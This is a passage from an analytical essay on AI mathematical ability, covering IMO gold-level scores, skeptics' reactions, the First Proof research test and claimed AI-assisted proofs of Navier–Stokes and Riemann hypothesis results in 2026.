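No published Lean result from 2026 has been shown to meet every rule. Kimi K3 with HOA comes closest, because the model is open-weight, the problems and proofs were in Lean, and it solved all six problems. But its developers do not claim that it stayed within the contestants' time limit, and they ran it after the problems were public. Meeting every rule may require only a properly timed run by a system released before the contest. But HOA may also be too slow, since its longest runs on other problems lasted 150 hours.

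### Reactions to the 2025 scores

Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, called Google's score "the much-desired milestone". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that a gold-medal score might end up looking like a moon landing for AI. Marcus and Davis called the scores "awfully impressive" but the moon landing comparison "simply preposterous", because the systems had shared 27th place in a contest for school students.

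Alexander Wei of OpenAI made a more careful case in the *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* thread, based on how long the best people need for one problem. They need about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 1 minute for MATH, 10 for the AIME and 100 for the IMO. Riehl used time to argue the opposite, noting that a research problem can take nine years rather than nine hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, nine years is about 1.1 million minutes, or roughly 10,000 times as long as an IMO problem. On Wei's scale, that leaves four more tenfold steps like the one from the AIME to the IMO.

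Buzzard made the same point from experience. He recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto whom Willison (2025) quotes, thought the gold immensely impressive. On whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, he wrote "Obviously not," though he allowed that some of the obstacles might soon be overcome or might already have been.

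### Did the goalposts move?

The complaint about skeptics is that they respond to each AI success by naming a harder test. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, made fun of them in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021. Judging the complaint requires comparing what the same person said before and after a result.

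To his credit, Burnham judged the solutions by the standard he had set before the contest. Buzzard's case is more mixed. In 2020 he doubted that computers could have a certain kind of idea, and in 2025 he said that olympiad ability was not research ability. He could consistently hold both of these distinct views, but a reader who remembered only the 2020 remark could easily feel that the test had changed.

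Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported the two gold-level scores, argued that AI lacks the "logic" for complex mathematics, and called a perfect score the last IMO milestone. A year later, two companies reported that the IMO's markers had given their AI systems perfect scores.

Marcus and Davis also called Eric Schmidt's prediction of "world-class" AI mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy". Schmidt, a former head of Google, had made the prediction shortly before the 2025 contest, so the deadline was around July 2026. "World-class" is a vague standard, but the best test from that period, First Proof, suggests that Marcus and Davis were right to doubt the date and too dismissive of AI's progress toward the goal.

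### First Proof

The skeptics' best reply is that contest problems are short and certain to have a solution. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, compares contests to chess, because the syllabus is fixed, a solution always exists and there is a large archive to train on. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, lists five ways in which research differs:

- A research problem may have no solution, or none that existing methods can reach. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms.
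- A technique that solved one problem often fails on the next.
- A proof may run to hundreds of pages, and one wrong lemma wastes everything built on it.
- It is hard to tell whether a partial result is worth anything.
- Published papers contain errors and leave out the failed attempts.

First Proof, a set of ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians released from their unpublished research in February 2026, tests several of these differences at once. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that the organisers tried language models themselves and got confidently worded proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those already existed. OpenAI believed that an internal model had solved at least five. But people had helped to varying degrees with many of the submissions, so nobody could say how much of the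 work the models had done.

The organisers controlled the second round much more strictly. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) explains that ten researchers each contributed a question they had solved but not published. The organisers ran the systems themselves and gave them no human help, and 30 mathematicians judged the answers. Only publicly available models could take part, which excluded Google's specialised research system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

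| Entrant | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich | ChatGPT, with three companies' models checking its answers | First, 6 of 10 |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Harness around ChatGPT | Second |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a harness | Third |
| Princeton | Harness mainly around Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fourth |

Three problems were not solved by any of the four systems. Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team said that on some problems the systems lacked one unexpected idea, while on others they had the right approach but could not carry out the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems were further from anything in the literature, but not necessarily harder. Several answers to one problem copied phrases from an earlier paper line by line without citing it.

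MathArena had given GPT-5.5 about 98% on the 2026 USAMO that spring, so a near-perfect contest score did not mean a near-perfect score on research lemmas. The headline comparison with humans is less informative, because the setters had by design solved all ten problems, each working in a field they knew well, and few mathematicians could solve problems from ten different fields. Since every problem had a known solution, First Proof could not test the skeptics' point about solvability.

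### Research results in autumn 2026

Open problems do test it. The first widely admired result came in May 2026, ten months after the first gold-level scores, when an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. Larger claims followed in the autumn, and some are better established than others.

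| Claim | Announced | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts (OpenAI) | September | Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. Critics dispute the credit and whether the Lean statement matches the problem |
| 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems (OpenAI) | October | About half unverified at release. Within days, three were gone because of a sign error and fourteen had revisions |
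| The Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude) | 20 November | Lean specialists certify both statement and proof |
| The Navier–Stokes result without an outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI) | 20 November | Lean library of about 600,000 lines. No independent check by the time of Liu's November notes, and the numerical part was unreleased |

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, and it governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, so checking the proof depends on programs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent proof checkers accepted the proof within a day.

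The usual worry remained that the Lean statement might be easier to prove than the original. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the specialists used two comparison tools to confirm that the statement is identical to the one already in mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) reports that a widely shared claim of a flaw has not persuaded experts. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance.

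This settles the third claim in one respect, because AI now matters for research mathematics, and sooner than Buzzard's and Riehl's remarks implied. Litt was literally right that no such proof was clearly on the horizon in July 2025, but one arrived sixteen months later. Yudkowsky adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected it in 2035. He also thinks the proof answers the suspicion that AI solves whichever famous problems happen to be easy for it, because people had been naming this problem for decades beforehand.

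The proof does not show that AI can do such research alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed the months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". AI systems entered in the IMO had to work without human help, so in that respect the contest is a cleaner test of AI ability than the proof.

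The result also gives Buzzard some of what he wanted from the Grand Challenge. Machines won olympiad gold with proofs written in prose, but a proof of 17 million lines is credible only because a proof assistant can check it. Riehl had said that she would accept AI mathematics only if it was formally verifiable.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) raise a newer objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that checking is not enough because a proof must be intelligible and give people understanding, which the AI proofs have not done. Mathematicians have long valued understanding, and Liu recommends a 1994 essay by William Thurston on the subject. Making it part of the definition of "proof" goes further, and the article's introduction calls this "a radical new definition". Applied to the olympiad dispute, the definition would also have an odd result. The IMO's graders found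 most of Gemini's 2025 proofs easy to follow, so those solutions to school problems would count as proofs while the verified solution of the Riemann hypothesis would not.
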